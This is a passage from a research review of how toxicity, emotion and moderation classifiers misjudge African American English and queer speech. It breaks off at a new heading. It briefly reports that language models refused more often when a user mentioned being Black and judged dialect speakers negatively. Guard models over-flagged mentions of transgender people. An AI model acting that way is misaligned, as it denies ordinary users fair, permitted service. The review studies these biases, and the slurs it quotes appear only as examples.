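Twitter does not record its users' dialects, so most of the toxicity studies rely on a dialect detector that Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor published in 2016. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) explain how it works in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. Blodgett's team collected American tweets with a location and looked up the racial and ethnic make-up of the small census area each one came from. They identified words associated with Black, white, Hispanic and Asian populations, then trained a model that treats every tweet as a mixture of four kinds of language and estimates the proportion of each. Researchers usually count text as AAE when the proportion associated with Black neighbourhoods is at least 0.8, and as "white-aligned" when the proportion associated with white neighbourhoods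 is that high.

Tweets that score high for AAE do contain the spellings, words and grammar that linguists describe. But the detector learned from word frequencies, and it can give a high score based on very little evidence. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) includes two sample tweets that reveal little about their authors' grammar. One reads only "Smh", short for "shaking my head", and has an AAE score of 0.90. The other celebrates a college football championship and scores 0.975 for white-aligned English.

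The detector also doesn't reliably identify an author's race. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) compared its AAE scores with the race Twitter users reported in a survey and found a correlation of only 0.21 (*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*). Many African Americans tweet without using AAE, and some people of other races use it. The detector was trained on tweets, so it may be less accurate on web pages.

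### From annotators' labels to false positives

Sap and colleagues traced the error through two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate-speech classifiers. Thomas Davidson and others published the first in 2017. Crowdworkers labelled 19,190 of its 24,783 tweets offensive, 1,430 hate speech and 4,163 neither. The second, published by Antigoni-Maria Founta and others in 2018, contained 99,996 tweets, including 27,150 labelled abusive and 4,965 labelled hateful. In both, tweets with higher AAE scores were more likely to have a negative label. The correlation was 0.42 for "offensive" in the Davidson collection and 0.355 for "abusive" in the Founta collection.

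These correlations alone do not prove that the annotators were biased. Both teams searched for tweets containing terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate-speech words, although Founta's team began with a random sample. Some of the terms are common in everyday AAE, so the searches over-represented AAE tweets that contained them. Such a collection has many AAE tweets labelled "offensive" and few labelled harmless, so a classifier trained on it can learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of offence.

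Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each collection and tested it on held-out tweets. The next table gives the false-positive rates for each label, measured against the annotators' judgements.

| Training collection | Label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
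| Founta | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Both classifiers also made the opposite mistake with white-aligned tweets. Among tweets not labelled harmless, the classifier trained on the Founta collection wrongly classed 30.5 per cent of the white-aligned ones as harmless, against 4.2 per cent of the AAE ones. Filtering with it would have removed more harmless AAE tweets and kept more of the abusive white-aligned ones.

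Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem, since on the Davidson collection the classifier was right about 94.3 per cent of AAE tweets and only 87.5 per cent of white-aligned ones. Together, the accuracy on AAE tweets and their false-positive rate of 46.3 per cent imply that annotators had labelled at least 87 per cent of the AAE test tweets offensive. A classifier could therefore score well on AAE by calling nearly every tweet offensive. The false-positive rate is also probably less precise than it looks, because it is calculated only from the small minority of AAE tweets not labelled offensive.

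Sap and colleagues could count an error only when a classifier disagreed with the annotators. If an annotator called a harmless AAE tweet offensive and the classifier did too, the classifier's answer counted as correct. The published error rates leave out these mistakes, which the classifiers learned from annotators, and so may understate how much harmless AAE the classifiers flagged.

The well-known finding that AAE tweets were "up to two times" more likely to be labelled offensive comes from a different test, in which Sap and colleagues ran the classifiers on two large sets of tweets without toxicity labels. In the first set, of 56 million tweets, the classifier trained on the Davidson collection gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7 per cent of being offensive, against 18.5 per cent for white-aligned tweets. The second set contained 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported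 their race, including 374 African Americans and 3,184 white people. The averages for these two groups were 20.0 and 13.5 per cent, a ratio of about 1.5. This smaller ratio would be expected if dialect raised the classifier's scores, because African Americans who tweet in standard English would lower their group's average. Both comparisons show bias only if the average tweet is equally offensive in both groups, an assumption that Sap and colleagues state.

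Davidson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using five training collections and simpler classifiers that count words and short phrases. They compared tweets by people whose language the detector rated, on average, as at least 80 per cent Black-associated or white-associated. The next table gives the share of tweets each classifier put in its most common negative category.

| Training collection | Category | Black-associated language | White-associated language | Ratio |
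|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The result held whether the labels came from crowdworkers, academics or, in the Waseem collection, feminist and anti-racism activists, so expertise in recognising abuse did not prevent it. An exception was the category "racism" in the Waseem and Hovy collection, which the classifier assigned more often to white-associated language, though to no more than 0.3 per cent of tweets in either group. Founta's team had estimated that between 0.1 and 3 per cent of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. If that is roughly right, then in both groups most of the tweets the classifier labelled abusive were harmless.

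### What annotators know and believe

Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators' ignorance of the dialect contributes to the error by having three separate groups of workers label 1,351 tweets. The control group saw only the text. The second group also saw which dialect an AI system had detected, and the third also saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Five workers in each group judged whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

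| Workers who answered "yes" about AAE tweets | Text only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to the worker | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to say that a tweet could offend anyone. Only the race condition significantly changed how offensive the workers themselves found the tweets. The text of the tweets stayed the same, so the dialect itself cannot explain the change. This is stronger evidence about annotators than the correlations in the existing labels.

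Besides naming the dialect, the experiment's instructions stated that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and that AAE speakers consider some of them harmless. Workers may have learned something about AAE, or they may have given the answer the instructions suggested. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that workers' wish not to seem prejudiced may have affected their answers. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and no panel of AAE speakers established which tweets were harmless. The experiment therefore shows that instructions can change annotators' labels, but not that the new labels were more accurate.

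Annotators' beliefs also make a small difference. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts, five of them in AAE. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.089, so those beliefs accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The correlation was −0.574 for posts that were hostile to Black people, which annotators with more racist beliefs rated as less racist. No belief or identity was significantly associated with how offensive people found the AAE posts.

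Contrary to what the researchers had expected, Black and white annotators did not differ detectably in how offensive they rated the AAE posts. Only 13 per cent of the participants were Black, so a modest difference could have gone undetected. A second experiment, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, again found no effect of race on ratings of AAE, but conservatives rated AAE posts as both more offensive and more racist, and people with more traditional values rated them as more offensive. An annotator's race is evidently a poor proxy for familiarity with AAE, since some white people know the dialect and not all Black people do.

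At least two of the five AAE posts in the first experiment were value statements. One poster wrote "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off" and advised readers to keep the space for somebody when both would benefit. Another criticised adults who feel accomplished for buying the same trainers as everybody else. A study of values needs to keep such posts, but the published results combine the ratings of all five, so they don't show how annotators judged these two.

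### Swear words, topic or grammar

One objection is that these classifiers respond to swearing, not dialect. AAE tweets in these collections contain more swear words, and a program designed to detect offensive language might reasonably flag them. The objection is especially strong for the Davidson collection because, according to Harris and colleagues, its "offensive" category covers any text with offensive words, whether or not it does harm. But Davidson and colleagues say annotators were told to judge the whole tweet rather than any particular word.

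Sap and colleagues recalculated the correlations for each word in turn, leaving out all the tweets that contained it. Almost all the correlations remained. The exception was the link between AAE and the "hateful" label in the Founta collection, which fell from 0.141 to 0.047 without tweets that contained the form of the n-word ending in "-a". This form is a reclaimed slur that many Black speakers use among themselves without hostility.

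Davidson and colleagues instead compared only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with this form of the n-word, the classifier trained on the Davidson collection labelled 57.8 per cent of those in Black-associated language as hate speech, against 64.5 per cent of those in white-associated language, which reversed the gap. It labelled more of the tweets in Black-associated language "offensive" instead, 41.8 against 34.7 per cent. Together, the two labels covered more than 99 per cent of the tweets in each group. A filter that removed tweets with either label would therefore treat the two groups alike for this word, but it would remove a far larger share of all tweets in Black-associated language, because the word appeared in 2.25 per cent of them and only 0.15 per cent of those in white-associated language.

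Such words account for only part of the difference. Without any restriction on wording, this classifier labelled 22.2 per cent of tweets in Black-associated language offensive or hateful, compared with 8.4 per cent of those in white-associated language, a gap of nearly 14 percentage points. The n-word and "bitch", the other word in the test, appeared in at most 4 per cent of the first group's tweets and under 1 per cent of the second's. Even if the classifier flagged every tweet containing them, they would explain only about a quarter of the gap. Other swear words could explain more, and so could subject matter. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, sorted the Founta tweets by topic and found that some topics were disproportionately associated both with AAE and with "abusive" labels. Those topics may attract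 more abuse, or annotators may have judged them more harshly.

Harris and colleagues tested the effects of swear words and grammar separately. They trained two classifiers based on BERT, a language model from 2018, one on the Davidson collection and one on the Founta collection. In about 6,000 AAE tweets that contained swear words, they replaced each swear word with a milder word of similar meaning, so that "Brittany dry ass" became "Brittany dry butt". The Davidson classifier flagged 99 per cent of the original tweets as offensive or hateful, and 66 per cent of the rewritten ones. The Founta classifier flagged 96 per cent of the originals as abusive or hateful, and 57 per cent of the rewritten ones.

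Word choice clearly made a large difference, as the critic would expect, but many tweets were still flagged without their swear words. Imperfect rewriting cannot explain all of these. In a check of 50 tweets, the method removed every swear word and preserved the meaning in 78 per cent. Even if the first classifier flagged every failed rewrite, it must also have flagged more than half of the successful ones. Some of those tweets may have been insulting, but others plainly were not, such as one telling a friend "Nah you my man bruh", which the classifier called offensive.

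Harris and colleagues listed AAE forms such as "he be", "finna" (about to) and "don't never", and compared tweets containing them with their whole sample of 50,000 AAE tweets. The first classifier called 28 per cent of the whole sample offensive, and between 25 and 29 per cent of the tweets with each of four kinds of grammar. The researchers concluded that these forms have little effect individually. But the comparison cannot show whether a classifier penalises AAE in general, because every tweet in the sample had an AAE score of at least 0.9, and such a penalty would inflate scores for tweets with and without the listed forms. Testing for a general penalty would require comparing the same statement in AAE and standard English, which Harris and colleagues recommend for future work.

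*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* by Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) includes a few pairs of similar sentences, one in standard English and one in African American English (AAE). Perspective, a Google toxicity tool that many websites have used, gave "I can't forget you" a score of 0.04 out of 1 and "Cant fuhgit you" a score of 0.24. The open-source tool Detoxify gave them 0.03 and 0.76. The two sentences have the same topic and neither contains a swear word, so the way the second was written raised its scores. A version of Detoxify designed to reduce bias still gave the second sentence 0.53. One pair can only illustrate the problem, and an unusual misspelling unrelated to AAE might also have raised the score.

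Resende and colleagues tested six toxicity and sentiment tools on tweets, YouTube film reviews and two sets of recorded interviews. They counted the expressions in each text that appear in *Black Talk*, Smitherman's dictionary of African American English (AAE), and estimated how scores changed with that count among texts with similar grammar and similar kinds of words. They also compared texts matched by meaning. AAE expressions repeatedly predicted more toxic or more negative scores, even among texts with nearly the same meaning. The effect was stronger in the online texts than in the interviews.

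This makes it unlikely that topic explains the whole difference, but the control for swearing may be incomplete. Resende and colleagues classified words with software called LIWC. Harris and colleagues, who used the 2007 edition of the LIWC dictionary, found that its list of swear words lacked many that are common in AAE and included many that are not. An analysis based on such a list would count the missing swear words as AAE expressions. The evidence supports an effect of dialect beyond topic and the most familiar swear words, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

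AAE speakers often use "ass" for emphasis or in place of a pronoun, so "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". In late 2018 Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95 per cent and the second 6 per cent. If a filter removes "You wrong for leaving his ass by himself", an estimate of values based on the remaining text misses a moral judgement, whether the swear word or the missing "are" triggered the flag. Knowing which one did helps engineers choose a remedy.

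### Anger that in-group readers did not find

Misclassifying emotion can distort an estimate of a writer's values even when no filter removes the text. A program that labels friendly teasing as anger may also record that the writer disapproves of whatever he is teasing a friend about. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, give the example of "You're a fool", which white readers may take as an insult but which is often playful among African Americans.

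They collected 2.7 million tweets that people in Los Angeles County had posted between 2010 and 2014. To measure AAE they looked for particular features, including habitual "be", a missing copula and the emphatic use of "ass", and did not rely on the Blodgett detector. They scaled each feature score to lie between 0 and 1 and took the average:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f_i-\min f_i}{\max f_i-\min f_i}$$

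Here *f_i* is a tweet's score for feature *i*, the minimum and maximum are that feature's lowest and highest scores, and *n* is the number of features. Dorn and colleagues treated tweets with *D* of at least 0.07 as high in AAE. The threshold is low because a short tweet can contain only a few of the features. Average scores were higher in neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents, but the measure, like the Blodgett detector, partly reflects profanity.

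The researchers then gathered labels for 875 tweets, about half of them high in AAE, and used only the judgements of African American annotators who spoke AAE. An emotion counted as present if two annotators saw it slightly or one saw it strongly. Among tweets without anger, SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier based on BERT, wrongly detected it in 25 per cent of those in general American English and 60 per cent of those in AAE. The GPT-based models in the test also wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in AAE.

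Different groups of annotators labeled the two kinds of tweet, which seems more likely to have reduced this gap than to have produced some of it. In-group annotators generally saw more emotion than the others did, except for disgust in AAE tweets, so their labels should have left fewer chances for a classifier to find anger in tweets labeled as having none. A more serious weakness is that the in-group had only three people, too few to represent a whole community, which is why Dorn and colleagues call their labels "silver" instead of "gold."

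Profanity was again a factor, as the models' and outsiders' answers correlated more strongly with AAE features that involve profanity than the in-group's answers did. In-group readers were evidently better at telling whether a swear word expressed anger.

Dorn and colleagues also compared predictions across neighbourhoods. In areas with a larger proportion of African American residents, the models predicted somewhat more anger (a correlation of 0.27) and slightly less joy (−0.10). Real differences in what people tweeted about could explain part of this. But a classifier that wrongly detects anger in AAE would produce the same pattern even if residents of every neighbourhood were equally angry. Someone using these scores to map public feeling could mistake dialect for anger, and collecting more tweets would not correct the error.

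### Language models as judges

Recent evidence does not show that current language models judge AAE more fairly than the classifiers of 2019, partly because recent tests may use older classifiers. Ghimire, for example, compared 10,000 AAE tweets with 10,000 in standard American English using toxic-bert, an earlier toxicity classifier whose makers now recommend a successor. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for standard English, a ratio of 1.9 (Ghimire reports 1.8). For "identity hate" the ratio was nearly nine, but both averages were below 0.05.

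A minority of high scores accounts for these averages. The median toxicity score for AAE was only about 0.05, so no ordinary threshold would have flagged more than half of the AAE tweets. Ghimire also reports a higher false-positive rate for AAE at nearly every threshold, but calculated it by assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. The successor library is Detoxify, in which Resende and colleagues had already found a bias against AAE expressions. Ghimire's result is therefore good evidence that a biased tool remains available, but is little evidence about the language models that may replace it.

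Those models can interpret context much better, but some have judged dialect more negatively than their answers about race would suggest. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested language models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), the models described African Americans in comparatively positive terms when a prompt mentioned race, but still made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. The contrast was especially strong in the newer models, which were trained with human feedback. A model's answers about African Americans are therefore a poor guide to how it will judge their writing.

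Human feedback usually enters this training through a reward model, a program that judges text by scoring possible answers so that the language model can learn to produce the ones people prefer. According to Haq and Saldías, Mire and colleagues found that reward models frequently preferred white mainstream English to AAE and steered conversations towards it, and were about 4 per cent less accurate on average for AAE texts. This accuracy gap is far smaller than those in the older toxicity classifiers, but the tasks are too different to treat the change as progress. A small preference could also matter more in a reward model, because training applies it repeatedly.

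Haq and Saldías found a result in the other direction when they audited two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with prompts on race, religion, gender and politics. The models refused more often when the user's introduction said "I'm Black Male", but almost never when the request used AAE and did not mention race. Their answers to the AAE requests were also less sanitised, particularly on politics and religion. Haq and Saldías conclude that the safety training responds to explicit words about identity more than to dialect. However, the AAE in the test was a single artificial opening line. The models were also answering questions, not judging other people's writing, so they might still misread a sermon or a joke in AAE.

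The closest recent tests of how well classifiers judge messages are in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), which examined five open moderation systems in eleven languages. The systems ranged from a keyword list to two current guard models, which are language models that screen messages for harm. Each system had to distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did this less accurately than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. If AAE followed the same pattern, a newer model that performed better in standard English might not perform better in AAE.

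Sabadin and colleagues did not test AAE as a separate variety, and two of the three work for a company, Tuteliq. Their results still show a weakness in most of the older AAE studies, which concentrate on false positives. A system that flags almost nothing in a language, as PolyLM did with French irony, has few false positives and so can appear to treat its speakers well. A fair test of how a language model judges AAE would therefore need both hostile and harmless statements, labeled by people who speak it. To measure sincerity, it would also need jokes, ritual insults and earnest moral claims that use the same grammar and swear words.

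## Reclaimed words, identity terms and queer speech

A classifier can misjudge a text because it is written the way a community's members speak, or because it mentions that community, whoever wrote it. Writing by and about LGBTQ+ people provides evidence of both errors. Some queer speakers use old slurs and mock insults affectionately, and words such as "gay" have raised the toxicity scores of harmless sentences. Nearly all of this evidence concerns toxicity or harm rather than sincerity. One well-known dataset has labels named for sincerity, but they measure something else.

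### Speech by a group and speech about it

Two invented sentences show the difference:

> Us old dykes look after our own.

> My gay neighbour sat with my mother every night until she died, and I call that love.

Both writers sincerely state a value. The first uses a slur for lesbians as a proud name for herself and her friends, and a program that doesn't recognise this use may flag her sentence as hateful. The second writer may be straight and uses no slang, but the word "gay" might trigger a flag anyway. If both sentences are removed, the evidence loses a queer person's own values and someone else's approval of a queer person.

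*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,405 sentences containing harmless queer slang from subtitles, Reddit and podcasts. It measured how well small language models trained on different mixtures of data predicted these sentences, and also scored the models on WinoQueer, a test of bias against queer people. The models that showed less bias tended to predict the slang worse. One possible reason is that a training mixture with little text by or about queer people contains few stereotypes but also little slang. Because the study tested prediction rather than classification, it doesn't show how many of these sentences a filter would remove.

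All the models did worse on slang from African American and Latin American queer communities than on slang with no ethnic association. Hate-speech detectors also scored terms from these communities as more toxic. Classifiers may therefore misjudge a Black drag performer's writing both for its queer slang and for its African American English.

### Affection in hostile words

LGBTQ+ people, like many Black speakers, have reclaimed some of the slurs once used against them. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, adopt Robin Jeshion's distinction between insular and pride reclamation. In insular reclamation, the word expresses camaraderie within the group, as when one gay man greets another with it. In pride reclamation, it expresses dignity in belonging to the group, as on a banner at a march.

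Drag culture also has a practice called reading. *Haute couture?* (2023), a study of the television contest *RuPaul's Drag Race*, describes it as aiming witty and often cutthroat mock insults at fellow drag queens. The study's title comes from one such insult, "Haute couture? More like haute glue!", which puns on hot glue to suggest that the rival's gown is barely holding together. Like players of the dozens, the performers trade insults to show their skill. Researchers who study queer language also describe mock rudeness as a way for LGBTQ+ people to build solidarity and prepare one another for hostility from outsiders.

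Reclaimed words and mock insults affect an estimate of values differently. A reclaimed word usually leaves the rest of the sentence literal, so a program can take "Us old dykes look after our own" at face value once it interprets "dykes" correctly. A mock insult is not literal, so a sincerity classifier would be right to flag "haute glue" as not an earnest judgement of a gown, but a toxicity classifier would be wrong to flag it as abuse. A team that used toxicity scores to measure sincerity would discard both kinds of text because both score as toxic.

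For *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score the toxicity of tweets by prominent American drag queens. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts received higher toxicity scores than those of white nationalists. The researchers also read the tweets and found cases in which Perspective did not account for the different meaning a conventionally offensive word had in LGBTQ+ speech.

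The comparison between accounts is weaker evidence of error than it seems. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, quote a common definition of toxic speech as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language "likely to make someone leave a discussion". A white nationalist who writes politely could deserve a low toxicity score on part of that definition, however hateful his aims. The misread tweets are better evidence because the researchers could compare the scores with what the words meant. But these tweets come from performers famous for their put-downs, and most queer people probably tweet differently.

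### Whether it helps to know the speaker

People often decide whether a slur is hostile by asking who said it. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested whether language models could do the same. From three million tweets by about 3,000 people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, they picked tweets that seemed to use a slur without hostility but that Detoxify had judged highly toxic. They removed the slur from each tweet to make 109 templates, then filled these with eight terms, including "queer" and "dyke". Because one classifier had already misjudged these tweets, the results apply to difficult cases and don't measure how often models misjudge queer people's tweets in general.

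Some of the templates are plainly value statements. One is a demand that straight film-makers stop putting a slur in their edgy shows. Another, with "queer" filling the gap, reads "intergenerational queer friendships are soooo important".

Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the posts, with two annotators per post. They decided whether each post would be harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur names, and whether it would be harmful if its author were an outsider. They considered 15.5 per cent of the posts harmful in the first case and 82.4 per cent in the second. Part of this gap comes from the instructions, which defined using a slur pejoratively, attacking a minority and several other acts as harmful only when an outsider did them.

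The models, by contrast, scored every text as if an outsider had written it. Their scores also depended heavily on which slur appeared. When the prompt gave no information about the author, the choice of slur explained at least 19 per cent of the variation in each large language model's scores, but at most 5 per cent of the variation in the annotators' judgements.

The most informative test used 464 posts whose wording made it clear that the author belonged to the group, for instance by saying "some of us". Dorn and colleagues published precision and recall for these posts. The recall figures are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which implies that only 15 of the posts were harmful, and from that one can estimate how many of the harmless posts each system flagged:

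| System | Post alone | Told that the author belongs to the group | Also given four worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | about 50% | not tested | not tested |
| Perspective | about 18% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | about 60% | about 35% | 15–22% |
| LLaMA 2 | about 45% | about 45% | about 15% |
| Mistral | about 28% | about 11% | about 5% |

Telling the models about the author clearly lowered the false-positive rates of GPT-3.5 and Mistral, and adding worked examples that explained the reasoning behind each score lowered them for all three language models. Dorn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the information brought limited improvement, since no model's F-score on these posts rose above 0.24. With only 15 harmful posts, however, a few dozen false positives are enough to keep an F-score low. Some of Mistral's improvement came from flagging fewer posts of every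 kind, including harmful ones. It caught 11 of the 15 harmful posts when it saw only the post, 6 when it was told about the author and 5 when it also had the examples. With the examples, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 still caught 11. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to newer systems, but the experiment suggests that a model can have trouble using a clue in the text even when it can use the same fact given in a prompt.

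For most text on the web, nobody can establish whether the writer belongs to the group that an identity term or slur names. Veloso and colleagues asked 33 volunteers to judge this, among other things, for sentences from their collection. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the volunteers' agreement with the project's main annotator was only 0.22 on this question, compared with 0.66 on whether a sentence was harmful. A filter that guessed at the writer's identity would often have little evidence, and a wrong guess could excuse real abuse.

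Knowing the author doesn't settle every case either. Chance and colleagues selected 100 texts for each of three slurs, one aimed at Black people, one at gay men and one at women. They recruited 21 annotators from those communities and asked them, among other things, whether each text should be reported as hate speech. Agreement within each community, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the slur against gay men and 0.21 for "bitch". When annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, their agreement about reporting reached only 0.18. Perspective's scores matched the annotators' answers better when they assumed the author was an outsider than when they assumed the author was a member of the group, except for "bitch", which people of all genders now use casually.

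The annotators in Dorn's study agreed far more often, on 83 per cent of posts when they assumed an in-group author. But most of those posts were harmless, so even independent guesses would often have matched. Dorn and colleagues also gave their annotators a detailed definition of harm and removed 88 posts on which the annotators disagreed completely. Chance and colleagues gave no training, and their interviews with seven annotators suggest that differences in personal history explain some of the disagreement. If members of a community differ this much, a classifier's false-positive rate for that community depends partly on which members supply the labels.

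### How identity terms become false signals

The second error can occur in sentences that contain no slang and insult nobody. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) records that in August 2017 Perspective gave "I am a white man" a toxicity score of 0.66 and "I am a white woman" 0.77. "I am a woman" scored twice as high as "I am a man". Perspective had improved greatly three years later, so these scores do not reflect its later performance.

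Lucas Dixon and colleagues explained in 2018 how a classifier comes to treat such words as signs of toxicity. People who write abuse often use the name of a group as an insult, so the name can be much more common in the toxic comments of a training collection than in the harmless ones. Suppose a team has 100,000 labelled comments, of which 10 per cent are toxic, and the word "gay" appears in 300 toxic comments and 100 harmless ones. A comment with the word is then toxic 75 per cent of the time, and a program that learns from word frequencies will raise its toxicity score for every later comment that contains it. This would be a mistake even if every label were correct, because people use the word harmlessly far more often in ordinary life than in the collection.

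Garg and colleagues explain that collecting tweets by searching for likely abuse, as the Davidson and Founta teams did, can make this worse. These searches may miss the wedding announcements, family news and prayers in which the same groups appear.

Dixon's team tested for the error with artificial sentences that differ only in the identity term. One of the measures for such tests is the false-positive equality difference:

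$$\text{FPED} = \sum_{t \in T} \left|\,\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t\,\right|$$

Here *T* is a list of identity terms, FPR is the false-positive rate on the whole test set, and FPR*ₜ* is the rate on sentences containing the term *t*. If the overall rate is 5 per cent, and the rates for "gay" and "Muslim" are 25 and 11 per cent, the two terms contribute 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26. A classifier that treated all terms alike would score 0.

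The sign of each difference doesn't affect the measure, so a term that the classifier flags too rarely counts the same as one that it flags too often. The measure also depends on the test sentences. A classifier could learn not to flag "I am a gay man" and still flag a joke that a gay man makes with his friends, if the joke contains plenty of slang but no neutral identity term.

### Identity mentions in filters and guardrails

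In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) looked for the second error in tools that developers use to build and run language models. They took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted sentences that mention a person's gender or region of origin. Some sentences contain a word such as "transgender", while others name a person whose gender or birthplace the researchers looked up in Wikidata, a public database. The study therefore measures how the tools treat writing about these groups, and doesn't identify who wrote it.

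The four filters were a list of slurs derived from Hatebase, the Shutterstock list of sexual words, the toxicity classifier from the Dolma training collection, and HateBERT, a classifier based on posts from banned Reddit communities. The three guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which are language models that screen requests and answers while a chatbot is in use. A guardrail affects an estimate of values only if a team also uses it to select text.

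| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Four of the seven systems flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. The other three did not, although the paper concludes that all seven over-flag. The same four systems also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men (30.1 against 19.4 per cent for Llama Guard). However, Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people less often than mentions of men.

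According to the paper, these percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they don't measure the share of ordinary sentences about transgender people that a filter would remove. For example, the four filters together might flag 100 out of 1,000 sentences about each group. If the Shutterstock list flagged 77 of the 100 transgender mentions and 49 of the 100 cisgender ones, its rates would resemble those in the paper, even though the four filters together would remove the same amount of text about each group.

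The published rates don't quite fit that description of the calculation, either. For cisgender mentions, the four filters' rates add up to only about 77 per cent, but they would add up to at least 100 per cent if every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter. The calculation may have included some unflagged sentences, or the filters may have used different thresholds at different stages.

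The guardrails' results are also ambiguous. Their verdicts agreed more closely with the Shutterstock list than with the other filters, so the guardrails may have reacted to sexual content near the transgender mentions rather than to the mentions themselves. Some of those passages may have been pornography, which the word list is meant to catch. Separating the two causes would require pairs of sentences that differ only in the person's identity, like those in Dixon's test.

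Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students, a man and a woman, decide whether they would remove each of 500 sentences by weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5 per cent of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of those that the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept praises "a blonde baby dyke and the African-American drag queen" as the most compelling characters in a story.

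Two students did the annotation, so these percentages depend heavily on individual judgement, and the students agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.46). The researchers also deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. This sample probably contains more doubtful flags than usual, so the students might have kept a smaller share if they had judged all flagged text.

They also didn't judge sincerity. Their reasons for keeping sentences included political viewpoints, in 54 cases, and first-person testimony, in 16, and both kinds of text can contain value statements. But they also kept an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, because removing it might make sex workers less visible. That may be reasonable, but the advertisement contains little information about anyone's moral views. The 88.5 per cent therefore can't be read as the share of flagged sentences that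 were sincere.

The largest regional difference is even harder to interpret. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3 per cent of Central American mentions, Qwen3Guard 98.7 per cent and Llama Guard 95.9 per cent, while the Dolma classifier flagged only 8.1 per cent. Rates so close to 100 per cent could come from a few pages, or from one advertisement repeated many times. The paper required at least 50 sentences for each region but doesn't report how many it had for Central America or how many documents they came from. Its confidence intervals treat every sentence as independent, so repeated text would look like stronger evidence than it is.

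### Questions labelled insincere

In 2018 the question-and-answer site Quora released a large collection of its users' questions, each labelled sincere or insincere, for a public machine-learning contest on Kaggle. A team that wants a sincerity classifier could easily turn to this collection. But Quora defined an insincere question as one its author intends as a statement instead of a request for useful answers. Signs of insincerity included an exaggerated tone about a group of people, disparaging content, false premises and sexual material meant to shock. Quora warned that the labels contained some errors.

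This definition can label a sincere value statement as insincere. Someone who writes "Why should any child go hungry in a country this rich?" is probably expressing a sincere moral conviction rather than looking for information, so her question fits Quora's main criterion for insincerity. Someone who sincerely asks a question based on a false rumour about gay people also risks the label, because the premise is false.

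Several of the signs concern hostility towards groups, so the names of those groups probably appear more often in questions labelled insincere. A classifier could then learn the same false signal that Dixon's team described in toxicity data, and flag a teenager's question about how to tell his parents he is gay. A team that used the classifier as a sincerity filter could discard his question because it contains the word "gay", and the question about hungry children because it expresses a moral view.

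## Lyrics, satire and testimony mistaken for one another

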